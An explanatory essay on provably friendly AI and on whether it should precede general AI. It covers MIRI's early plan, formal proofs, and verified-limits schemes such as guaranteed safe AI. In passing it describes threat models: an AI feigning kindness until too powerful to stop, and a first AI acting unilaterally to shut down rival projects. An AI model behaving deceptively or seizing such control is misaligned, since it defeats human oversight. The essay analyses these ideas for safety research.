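# Whether Provably Friendly AI Is Feasible, and Whether It Should Come Before General AI

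## Provable friendliness and the two questions

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose aims are good for people and stay good as the system improves itself. The term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and others there wanted mathematical proof that the aims would hold, not just good intentions and careful testing, and they wanted the proven system to exist before anyone reached general AI by cruder means. Since the 2000s, people have argued over whether anyone can produce such a proof and whether a system that has one should come first, often treating the two questions as one.

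General AI, which much of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across fields. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists calculation and chess among the tasks at which machines already beat people, and says the human advantage is in adapting to radically new problems. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

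The step from general AI to superintelligence might be short. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own intelligence, that the improved machine would find still more to improve, and that machines would soon leave people far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing pressures on its speed. Every gain makes the AI a better AI researcher, but the easy gains run out first. They leaned towards a fast explosion. Self-modification, in which an AI changes its own code or trains its successor, might involve a million successive changes. They saw that safety would require the AI's aims to survive all of them, a property called goal stability.

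The "cruder means" are brute-force methods that would reach general AI through large amounts of computation and search, without a theory of why the result works. A participant in *Design, Implement and Verify*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, described this as running an opaque optimisation process, such as "a single really big neural network", on a lot of hardware and hoping. Today's leading models fit that description rather well, since they are very large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computation.

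### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof gives its reasoning in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in languages like Lean, which dates from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean has spared mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand that new proofs used to require. A small trusted program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each proof regardless of who wrote it. Formal verification applies the same method to engineering by proving that a program or system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

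The obvious first specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that the output must be in order. If the output is b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, then bᵢ ≤ bⱼ whenever i < j. But a program that throws its input away and returns an empty list meets this specification for every possible input, because an empty list has no two items out of order. A proof checker will correctly accept a proof of this. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture, describes another program that meets the specification without sorting, by ignoring the data and filling the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on.

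A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the counting, a program that silently deletes duplicates would pass. *Week 9*, a lesson in an online programming course, gives both clauses in Lean, with a full proof that a simple program called insertion sort satisfies them. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place in a list that is already in order. The proof works by induction. An empty list is in order, and putting one more item in its place in an ordered list keeps the list in order, without losing or adding any others. So the program sorts lists of one item, therefore of two, and so on for every length, which is more cases than any amount of testing could cover.

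The proof about the empty list was valid, but it proved the wrong statement. A proof checker can't catch a wrong specification, because it has no access to what the programmer had in mind. A University of Maryland course on verified programming teaches students to test a specification by proving that it has the properties they expect. This helps, but someone still has to think of the right properties.

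The same division between statement and proof holds at any scale. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For the statement, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the Lean sentence that expresses the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that sentence. For the proof, dozens of people compiled the library, and several separate checkers accepted the result. It helped a great deal that mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, whereas there is no agreed statement of what "good for people" means.

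Proof checkers have faults too. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's core checker and its rivals during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Faulty checkers seem more manageable than bad specifications, because anyone worried about one checker can run the proof through several others, but none of them will catch a bad specification.

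Cryptographers have met the problem in practice. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* describes how Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that decrypting messages in his system without the key would be as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could make the system much easier to break by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was still true, but its formal definition of security did not cover that kind of attacker.

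### What "provably friendly" has meant

People who argue about provable friendliness often mean different things by it. Some mean a proof about the AI's aims, some a proof about its outputs, and some a proof about outcomes in the world. A decisive objection to one kind of proof may not apply to another.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted a proof about an AI's aims. They conceded that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with its environment will turn out. In their example, nobody could have established by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have revealed that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. A proof about an AI's aims would be far more ambitious than that inspection, because it would establish that the AI's code pursues a certain goal and that any code the AI writes to replace its own will pursue the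 same goal. They hoped such a proof was possible because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, so people can reason about code on a chip much as they reason about arithmetic.

MIRI later gave the same reading of Yudkowsky's talk of proof, saying that he probably wanted proofs about the AI's internal structure to raise confidence in it, and never a theorem about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many people heard it as a promise of certainty. In a 2005 message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky justified using proof by arguing that if the underlying axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In an informal argument, each step adds its own chance of error, and an argument covering a million self-modifications would have a lot of steps.

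Even a perfect proof about an AI's aims would not rule out disaster. An AI that provably aims to cure people could still poison them through a mistake in its chemistry.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring proofs about an AI's outputs. The AI, which may be inscrutable or even hostile, must prove that each action or program it proposes meets a human-written specification. Cheap, reliable hardware checks the proof before the action is taken or the program is run. The idea builds on proof-carrying code (software that comes with a formal proof of its own compliance), which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to determine the AI's goals, since a proof can be valid even if its author is malicious.

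How useful a proof is depends on what the specification mentions. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which depends mostly on what the computer does with its inputs. They also want AI systems that design biochemicals to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". That is much harder to treat as a fact about the system's outputs, because whether a molecule harms someone depends on the person's body.

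In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write that verifying anything about outcomes requires a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, people can verify only specifications that relate the AI's inputs to its outputs. The paper uses "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs that check an AI or its outputs against a specification relative to a world model. The result is a theorem that harm stays within a stated bound if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics would not establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

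Many critics have taken "provably friendly" to mean an unconditional proof about outcomes, and they are right that such a proof isn't feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who builds general AI systems, as saying that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more everyday example. An engineer might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a certain program cannot change memory cell 2. But if the program carries out a "rowhammer" attack, rapidly rewriting cells 1 and 3 on either side, the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the computer's transistors behave ideally.

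Rowhammer is also a problem for proofs about aims, because the 2010 argument relied on chips being almost perfectly deterministic. Engineers can build in protection against random faults, but that protection may not stop faults that an intelligent attacker looks for. Proofs about aims and outputs therefore also rest on physical assumptions, though on far fewer than a claim about what happens to humanity. MIRI described its own expectations as "If we prove it correct, it might work."

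### Two questions, often asked as one

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began an *Interview series on risks from AI*, emailing researchers a set of questions and posting their answers on LessWrong. One of his questions was how important it was to work out how to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before attempting to build an AI capable of radical self-modification. The question was only about the order of work and presupposed that proof is possible. Several researchers challenged that assumption in their replies.

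Pei Wang, another builder of general AI systems, answered in Kruel's *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI* that making AI provably friendly was like making an aeroplane provably safe or a baby provably ethical. Wang argued that nobody can define the goal accurately and that experience will shape much of a learning AI's behaviour. Wang also wondered what would have happened if someone had asked the Wright brothers to work out provable safety before they built anything. J. Storrs Hall, author of a book on machine ethics, compared the demand to forbidding births until parents can prove from a baby's DNA that it will never sin. William Uther, who answered a slightly different version of the question, took no position on whether proof was possible, but thought the goal was worthwhile for a few researchers and not urgent. After readers objected that respondents could not know what "provably friendly"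 meant, Kruel dropped the phrase and asked instead how important it was to research the risks.

Wang's reply contains two separate arguments. The point about definitions concerns whether proof is feasible. The Wright brothers example concerns what to do in the meantime, and it works only if the world can survive a failed first attempt. The world could survive a crashed aeroplane, but someone who doubts that it could survive a failed superintelligence can agree with Wang that proof is impossible and draw the opposite conclusion about what to do.

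Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, judge that provably Friendly AI "is not achievable". They conclude that serious work on general AI should start sooner, while slow hardware still gives ethical theory time to keep up, and before less scrupulous groups can "rush ahead with brute force approaches". On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call such proof probably impossible, even in principle, but they advise stopping. They claim that building superintelligence at the present level of knowledge would predictably kill everyone. They accept that society should take justified risks, and they do not require a proof of friendliness before anyone goes ahead.

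Optimism about proving friendliness does not settle whether the proof should come before general AI either. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, Sotala and a colleague argue that developers who ignore friendliness will probably finish before those working towards a provably friendly design. They also doubt the proof, but their argument about speed applies even to a flawless proof, which could still arrive second. Answering one question does not answer the other, though the two affect each other in practice because a harder proof takes longer.

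These disagreements have led to four positions. The first is to prove a design safe and build it before anyone builds general AI another way. The second is to put verified limits around an AI that is itself unverified. The third is to make imperfect systems safer step by step, without proof. The fourth is to build no general AI for now, whether proven safe or not. Their supporters disagree on five points: whether anyone can write friendliness down as a specification, what logic and computability theory rule out, how far verification has progressed for real software and neural networks, whether general AI or provable safety is harder to achieve, and whether a first safe system could restrain later AI systems.

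## The case for proving a design safe and building it first

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute developed the case for a proven design between about 2001 and 2013. The fullest version is a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to replace their links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the chapter.

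Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains some of the most useful material. It is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting in which Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, debated three doubters: Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

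The case has four premises. Most of the aims an AI could have would harm people. An AI that improves itself will rewrite itself many times and could lose good aims. Nobody can add safety to a finished design. The first system to improve itself settles the outcome for everyone. If all four are true, somebody has to work out how to build an AI with good, stable aims before anybody builds any other kind.

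### The four premises

In the chapter, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. Two AI designs, he writes, might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that the danger comes from competition for resources, not from this variety alone. An AI can achieve almost any aim better with more energy and matter. People need both to live, and an AI with no interest in people has no reason to leave them any. It might, for example, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some project of its own. Such an AI might also imitate kindness until it was too powerful for anyone to stop, so its early good behaviour would be poor evidence that it was safe.

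Even the doubters accepted this as a claim about all possible aims. Amodei agreed that "in some mathematical sense" most possible AIs are paperclip maximisers, the standard example of an AI that cares only about making more paperclips. But developers don't pick an AI at random from the space of possible minds, any more than a car maker picks a random arrangement of atoms. The premise implies that good aims are unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't establish how often people trying for good aims would fail. Yudkowsky himself warns in the chapter against predicting what "AIs" in general will do, and says the task is to choose one particular design whose good effects somebody can justify.

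The second premise is about self-modification. People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a clever enough AI could rewrite any part of itself, including its aims. He answered that being able to change your aims doesn't give you a reason to. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Likewise, an AI that wants to help people will avoid turning itself into one that doesn't, as long as it correctly predicts what each change will do.

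That last condition may not hold, because an AI could misjudge a change and damage its aims by accident. Yudkowsky thought such damage would be unusually hard to repair. If a fault makes an AI believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can find the fault. As he put it in 2013, "reality bites back" when beliefs are wrong. But no prediction fails when a fault alters a tenth of what the AI values, and the altered AI would then protect its new values for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill.

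The third premise dates back to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would stop working once the AI improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could contain an AI by force. In the later chapter, he applies the same rule to programmers who hope to control an AI through a "reward button" or by keeping it away from its own source code. If the AI would hurt you whenever it got the chance, you have already built the wrong AI, and extra safeguards can't be relied on to save you.

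By 2013 he was making the case in terms of design, arguing that a Friendly architecture would have plenty of places inside it where any method that works will do, but that trying to add one to a system built from whatever works would probably fail. Muehlhauser compared starting with the architecture to writing autopilot software, which engineers structure quite differently from ordinary programs because they want guarantees about what it will do. He expected the quickest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning, structured nothing like autopilot software.

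Amodei asked whether a visual system that Google had built without considering safety would spoil a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use one if it relied on a well-understood learning method and only formed beliefs. He was worried about the parts that choose actions, and above all those that control self-modification. This makes the premise much narrower than "safety from the ground up" suggests. Steinhardt didn't accept a sharp line even there. He said that the more safety research people have done, the later in development they can add its results.

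For the fourth premise, Yudkowsky uses the example of the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly piled up layers of uranium and graphite. Each fission in the pile caused an average of k further fissions. With k at 0.9994, a reaction dies away. On 2 December Fermi ran the pile with k at 1.0006, and its activity doubled about every two minutes, because two minutes is about 1,200 generations of neutrons and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2. Researchers might likewise improve an AI slowly and steadily, then see a sudden jump once each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement. The comparison shows how a jump could happen, but not that one will, since k for an AI could drop back below one as the easy improvements run out.

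A jump matters because of what the leading system could do with it. In the chapter, Yudkowsky assumes that the first AI past some key threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly. He also assumes that a friendly one could stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or find some other way to keep people safe. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, then invents nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) six hours before the rival and uses it to shut down the rival's work.

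Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book of the same name, calls some of the chapter's claims about speed implausible but says the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. This is a fair point about the danger, but the plan to build a safe system first requires that system to be able to stop every dangerous one that follows. An important first-mover advantage may not be enough for that, since companies often have one and still face plenty of rivals. MIRI's researchers later discussed stopping those dangerous systems under the name "pivotal act".

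### Why they thought a proof was possible

The hope of proving a design safe depends on distinguishing what an agent is trying to do from what will happen. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You know where the friend is trying to go, even though you can't predict any of the turns.

Someone reading Deep Blue's code might have been able to tell that it was trying to win, but not whether it would beat Kasparov. That aim could be turned into a theorem, for example that in every legal position the program picks the move that scores highest under a given rule. Proving it would require facts about the program and the chip that runs it, but none about the opponent. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the aim was the part most worth guaranteeing, because an agent whose tactic fails can correct its picture of the world and try again, but only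 if it still has the right aim.

Deep Blue makes the job look easier than it would be. It was confined to a chessboard, and chess has an agreed definition of winning. Steinhardt pointed out that people were confident Deep Blue wouldn't build an army of nanorobots, even though its workings were hard to follow. Yudkowsky attributed that confidence to the machine's confinement to the chessboard and its limited power, neither of which would apply to a general AI.

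Engineers had already verified chips with 155 million transistors, Yudkowsky writes, and the designs had to be right because a chip can't be patched after it ships. An engineer chose the intermediate steps of the proof, a program filled in the details of each step, and a simpler program checked the result. The work took both people and programs, because people make mistakes and the programs of the time couldn't find their way through the huge number of possible proofs. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would combine a person's ability to find large designs with a computer's reliability, and use both on its own code. AI has now done something very like this in mathematics, as with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026.

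He also had a reply to the claim that logic rules such proofs out. No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers build chips that multiply anyway, because they choose designs they understand. (Proofs about an AI's own successors have a further difficulty, which comes from a result called Löb's theorem.)

By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing an AI that would reason about the world with probabilities and would sometimes be wrong. But its self-modification would have at its core "something that always works, because it is like theorem-proving". Muehlhauser expected a safe AI to also need ordinary testing and spare hardware, much as a Mars rover does.

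Steinhardt wanted to rely more on statistics. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees to show that if a thousand draws from a barrel go well, the next will probably go well too, but he didn't think a superintelligence would be another draw from the same barrel. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, and it passes ten thousand tests. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them and no longer tries to make people happy.

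Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that brittle would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. His reply counters their objection, because an AI can understand the world very well and still have an aim its makers never intended. Whether it supports proof in particular is less clear. The programmers needed to know what their AI was aiming at, and a formal proof is only one way of finding out. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to make transparent.

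### How small risks add up

The strongest reason for wanting proof rather than just careful checking is the number of changes made to an AI's code. Suppose each change independently has a probability p of ruining the AI's aims. Its aims then survive N changes with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested a million changes but put no figure on p. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. With a billion changes, failure is almost certain, and the chance of avoiding it is less than one in 10^400. For the AI to have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a million changes without a failure, p would have to be about one in a hundred million. Testing could hardly establish a figure that low, because reasonable confidence would require about 300 million trials in a row without a failure.

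This argument depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If each change has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, and anything able to spoil one change would spoil them all, the chance of failure over a million changes is still only one in a million. If the possible failures never overlap, so that at most one change can ever go wrong, the chance is 100 per cent. The same p is consistent with any total risk between these two figures. Since one AI would be making all the changes, with much the same methods, its errors would probably overlap quite a lot.

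The risk might also shrink as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If the first change has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, and each later change is 1 per cent less risky than the one before, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many changes the AI makes. But the changes might become harder to check as the AI becomes more complicated. The 63 per cent figure illustrates how repeated risks can build up and is not a forecast.

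A proof helps by replacing many separate risks with one shared risk. If the AI accepts only changes it can prove will preserve its aims, the remaining risk is that the proof states the wrong thing, assumes something false or got past a faulty checker. Suppose that risk is 5 per cent.

| Number of changes | Chance of failure with separate risks of one in a million | Chance of failure with one shared risk of 5 per cent |
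|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 billion | almost 100 per cent | 5 per cent |

The value of a proof depends on how many changes there are and how independent their risks are. A proof with a 5 per cent chance of resting on a mistake would be little comfort for a thousand changes but a huge improvement for a million. The 5 per cent is invented, though, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real number, which might also change over time. For example, an AI that moved to new kinds of hardware would need new assumptions about how that hardware behaves, and each one could be false.

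A proof of goal stability also makes one kind of mistake worse. Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, where the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, where they build the wrong thing. A proof that an AI will keep its aims protects against the first, but if the programmers chose the wrong aims, it also means the AI will keep those through a billion changes.

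### Everyone, most people or one project

Even a perfect design would be little use if somebody else built a dangerous AI first. In the chapter, Yudkowsky sorts strategies for dealing with this by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a single person or small group can wreck it. A majority strategy needs most of a large body, such as a country's voters or the members of the UN. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete one piece of work. He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable and majority ones took decades and a good deal of luck. Raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing world politics.

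How much damage one AI can do determines whether most AIs need to be friendly or all of them do. A majority is enough if the first powerful AI can't cause a catastrophe alone and many friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Researchers could then copy each other's successes, and the law could punish the careless. In the worst case, a single unfriendly AI could destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI would be strong enough to stop people from building more. Every AI would then have to be friendly, and Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed because people who kept building AIs would eventually build an unfriendly one.

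He thought a third case was the most likely, in which the first AI to pass the threshold determines the outcome for everyone. One project could then save everyone, but it would have to get Friendly AI right on its first attempt, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky wasn't certain that AI would improve in a sudden jump, but he argued for preparing for one, because a bridge designed for trucks will also carry cars. If AI improved slowly, a project that had prepared for a jump could switch to helping most developers make their AIs friendly, whereas a plan designed for slow improvement would fail completely if the jump came. This is sensible engineering, but the bridge comparison leaves out time. A stronger bridge takes longer to build, and a local strategy works only for the project that finishes first.

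He didn't expect regulation to delay AI for long, since laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. More computing power lets people build AI with less understanding of how it works, and he saw no obvious way for it to make Friendly AI easier. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give over competitors. The point about laptops looks weaker for today's leading models, which need data centres that are fairly hard to hide.

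In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes realising in late 2002 that the AI he had set out to build a few years earlier would have been fatal. He concluded that the only safe rule would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful general AI. A project that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race, and its perfect design would come too late to matter. Legg preferred to make the first powerful system as safe as possible, even if that wasn't very safe. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala later developed a similar objection.

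An example with invented numbers shows where they differ. Suppose a project that launches today has an 80 per cent chance of being first and a 10 per cent chance of being safe, while waiting changes those figures to 10 per cent and 50 per cent. Launching today gives an 8 per cent chance of a safe first system, and waiting gives only 5. Yudkowsky would reject the 10 per cent chance of safety for launching today. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that a project either gets over or doesn't, with no credit for beating its rivals. If an unfinished theory gives almost no chance of safety, waiting is much better, even with a slim chance of being first. Another commenter replied that this attitude could cause serious problems if the problem isn't pass or fail.

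### Who was going to build it

Fair evidence suggests that Yudkowsky meant the institute to build the system itself. In the 2008 essay he challenges readers to name anyone else who says they intend to build a general AI, can't do it yet, and are working out what they don't know. He told commenters that his past failures had kept him from writing code "as yet", and that he was preparing in case someone else had to take over. In Open Philanthropy's transcript he says civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser thought it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a team at a non-profit could finish before the rest of the world.

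Other statements make the plan look less central. The 2010 paper says that the institute aimed to seed research programmes and was too small to do all the research itself, and it doesn't mention building a system. Three years later Yudkowsky said the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", as long as the project that did it cared far more about safety than any that then existed. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a secret Friendly AI project well ahead of MIRI's, he would simply conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody else was working on it. It seems most likely that he wanted some careful project to build general AI first and expected no one else to run one, which left the institute as the builder by default. MIRI has since given up the plan and argues for stopping instead.

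Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for a team Yudkowsky had picked himself. He wanted Friendly AI to become an academic field like string theory, and he expected researchers to make more progress once they had advanced AI systems to experiment on. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without someone having built an unfriendly one five years earlier.

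He estimated that only a tenth of the work was getting the AI's aims right, and the other nine tenths was building the rest of the AI carefully enough for those aims to survive self-improvement. Publication was therefore risky too, because a careless group could use much of that knowledge to build a general AI without the aims. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy makes proofs harder to check, and the plan depends on proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify Alpöge's proof within a day because it was public, and a secret project wouldn't have that kind of help.

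## The case for verified limits around an unverified AI

Yudkowsky wanted a proof about the AI itself, but another group of researchers would leave the AI unverified and require a proof of everything it does. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple concedes that formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible", but thinks people could probably use such an AI to find solutions to ambitious problems and then verify the solutions.

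If this works, it avoids much of what made the earlier plan hard. The AI can be one of the neural networks that companies are building anyway, rather than a new kind of general AI that suits proofs, and nobody has to keep its aims stable through a million changes. People still have to state precisely what the AI may do, and someone or something has to prove that each action complies.

### Proofs from an AI nobody trusts

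Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proofs being far easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and with just two symbols there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so a blind search becomes hopeless as n grows. Checking means going through a single string line by line. One checker that covers nearly all of mathematics is about 300 lines of Python. People have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the AI or its proof, which could be a billion lines long.

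They also expected AI to get much better at the search, partly by breaking proofs into pieces. An AI that can split a 40-symbol proof into two halves of 20 has about 2 million strings to try instead of a trillion. It must first guess the right halfway point, which takes some mathematical skill.

Their paper calls this the only path to controllable general AI. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. So if there is no proof that it will never do a particular harmful thing, there must be a way to make it do that thing, and a clever enough AI may find it.

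This is correct for a finite machine, and one hardly needs Gödel to show it. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either include a harmful state or prove that the machine can't reach one. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A safe system can therefore have a proof of its safety that no one ever finds. The theorem also covers only the machine, not the people and equipment around it.

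A more modest version of the argument is about confidence. Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, accepts that an AI that learned human morality by reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be safe, but can't see how anyone could become sure enough of that to deploy it. Engineers often settle for less than proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent a decade. Engineers achieved this without formally proving each bridge safe. But a hostile AI, unlike a river, might search for weak points, which is a decent reason to ask for more than bridge builders do.

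### From a trained network to verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final deployed systems to be neural networks, because the insides of a large network look far too messy to verify. They want to use networks for learning, then move what the networks have learned into ordinary code.

They divide the work into four steps: discovering the knowledge and algorithms for a task, writing the specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code meets it. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. Networks were already better than people at the first step for many tasks, such as translation. People would still write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they had left out.

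They think code can replace a network because a network's great advantage is in learning. A small change to the numbers inside a network makes a small change to its errors, so training can repeatedly adjust the numbers in whichever direction reduces the errors. A search through all possible Python programs can't be guided this way. Once training is over, the network is one way of doing a calculation, and ordinary code that does the same calculation might run as fast or faster.

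One proposed test is to train a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then have an AI recover whatever sorting method the network has learned. Somebody could then write that method as code and prove it correct, as with insertion sort.

There are two ways to extract the knowledge a network has learned. The network could write it down, much as a physicist writes down the laws of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this may require general AI, in which case the method would become available only after the danger had arrived. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's network from the inside, which would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute.

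Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, also conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export. Cats can't write code at all, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python. Tegmark says that if Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than send Bengio up to steer. AI can already write both the code and the proof for many small test programs.

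Cats and people aren't much evidence for a trend, though, and people are still bad at exporting some kinds of knowledge. Hardly anyone could write down how they recognise a friend's face, for example. If a lot of what makes general AI useful is like that, the verified code will be much less capable than the network it came from, and companies will be tempted to deploy the network instead. Extracting the code also requires running the untrusted network, which needs to be contained in the meantime.

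### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general framework, in which the deployed system can still be a neural network. The framework combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, which establishes how well the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen and done so far. Let M be the set of world models that people want to allow for. In its simplest form, the certificate is a proof that

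P(harm | π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

The left side is the probability of harm if the AI follows π and the world behaves as m describes, and ε is the largest risk that people will accept. The paper's own definition is broader because its specification scores each pair of policy and world model from 0 to 1, and the verifier may estimate the score instead of proving a limit on it.

The formula treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. If people know the odds of an event, such as a machine breaking down, they can put those odds in a world model. If they don't know the odds, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, they can include a separate model for each possibility, and the policy has to be safe under all of them. This second method is useful for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a general AI. The world model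 can instead list the ways a person might behave, and the verifier must find the policy safe for each one.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggested balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid as one use. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI proposes a policy for the next hour that includes holding 600 megawatts in reserve. Two power stations supply 500 megawatts each, and each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing during the hour, independently of the other. Demand may be anything from 0 to 200 megawatts above the forecast, and nobody knows the odds, so M has a model for every level in that range. The specification requires the chance of a blackout to be at most one in 10,000.

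The verifier rejects the policy. If demand is 200 megawatts above the forecast and one station fails, the grid is 700 megawatts short and has only 600 in reserve. Under that world model, the chance of a blackout is about one in 500. The verifier returns this case to the AI, which proposes a reserve of 750 megawatts. Only the loss of both stations can now cause a blackout, and the chance of that is at most one in a million, so the new policy passes.

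But a storm could bring down both stations at once. If M includes a model in which the chance of such a storm is one in 5,000, the new policy fails too, and the AI has to find a reserve of 1,200 megawatts. If the people who built M forgot about storms, the verifier approves 750 megawatts on the basis of a valid proof, even though the real risk is double the limit.

This example has few enough cases to check by hand, but a real grid has far too many, particularly with a neural network in control. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 successor to Dalrymple's plan, suggests having AI search for a neural certificate, a learned mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A simple version of one kind, called a supermartingale, gives every state of the grid a danger score that is never below zero, and gives every blackout a score of at least 1. If the policy never makes the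 expected score go up, from any state and under every model in M, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is no more than the starting score. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow and never gets better than fair odds has at most a one in 100 chance of ever reaching £100. Such a policy passes if the grid's starting score is ε or less, and the verifier only has to look one step ahead from each state instead of following every possible future.

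### When the model is wrong

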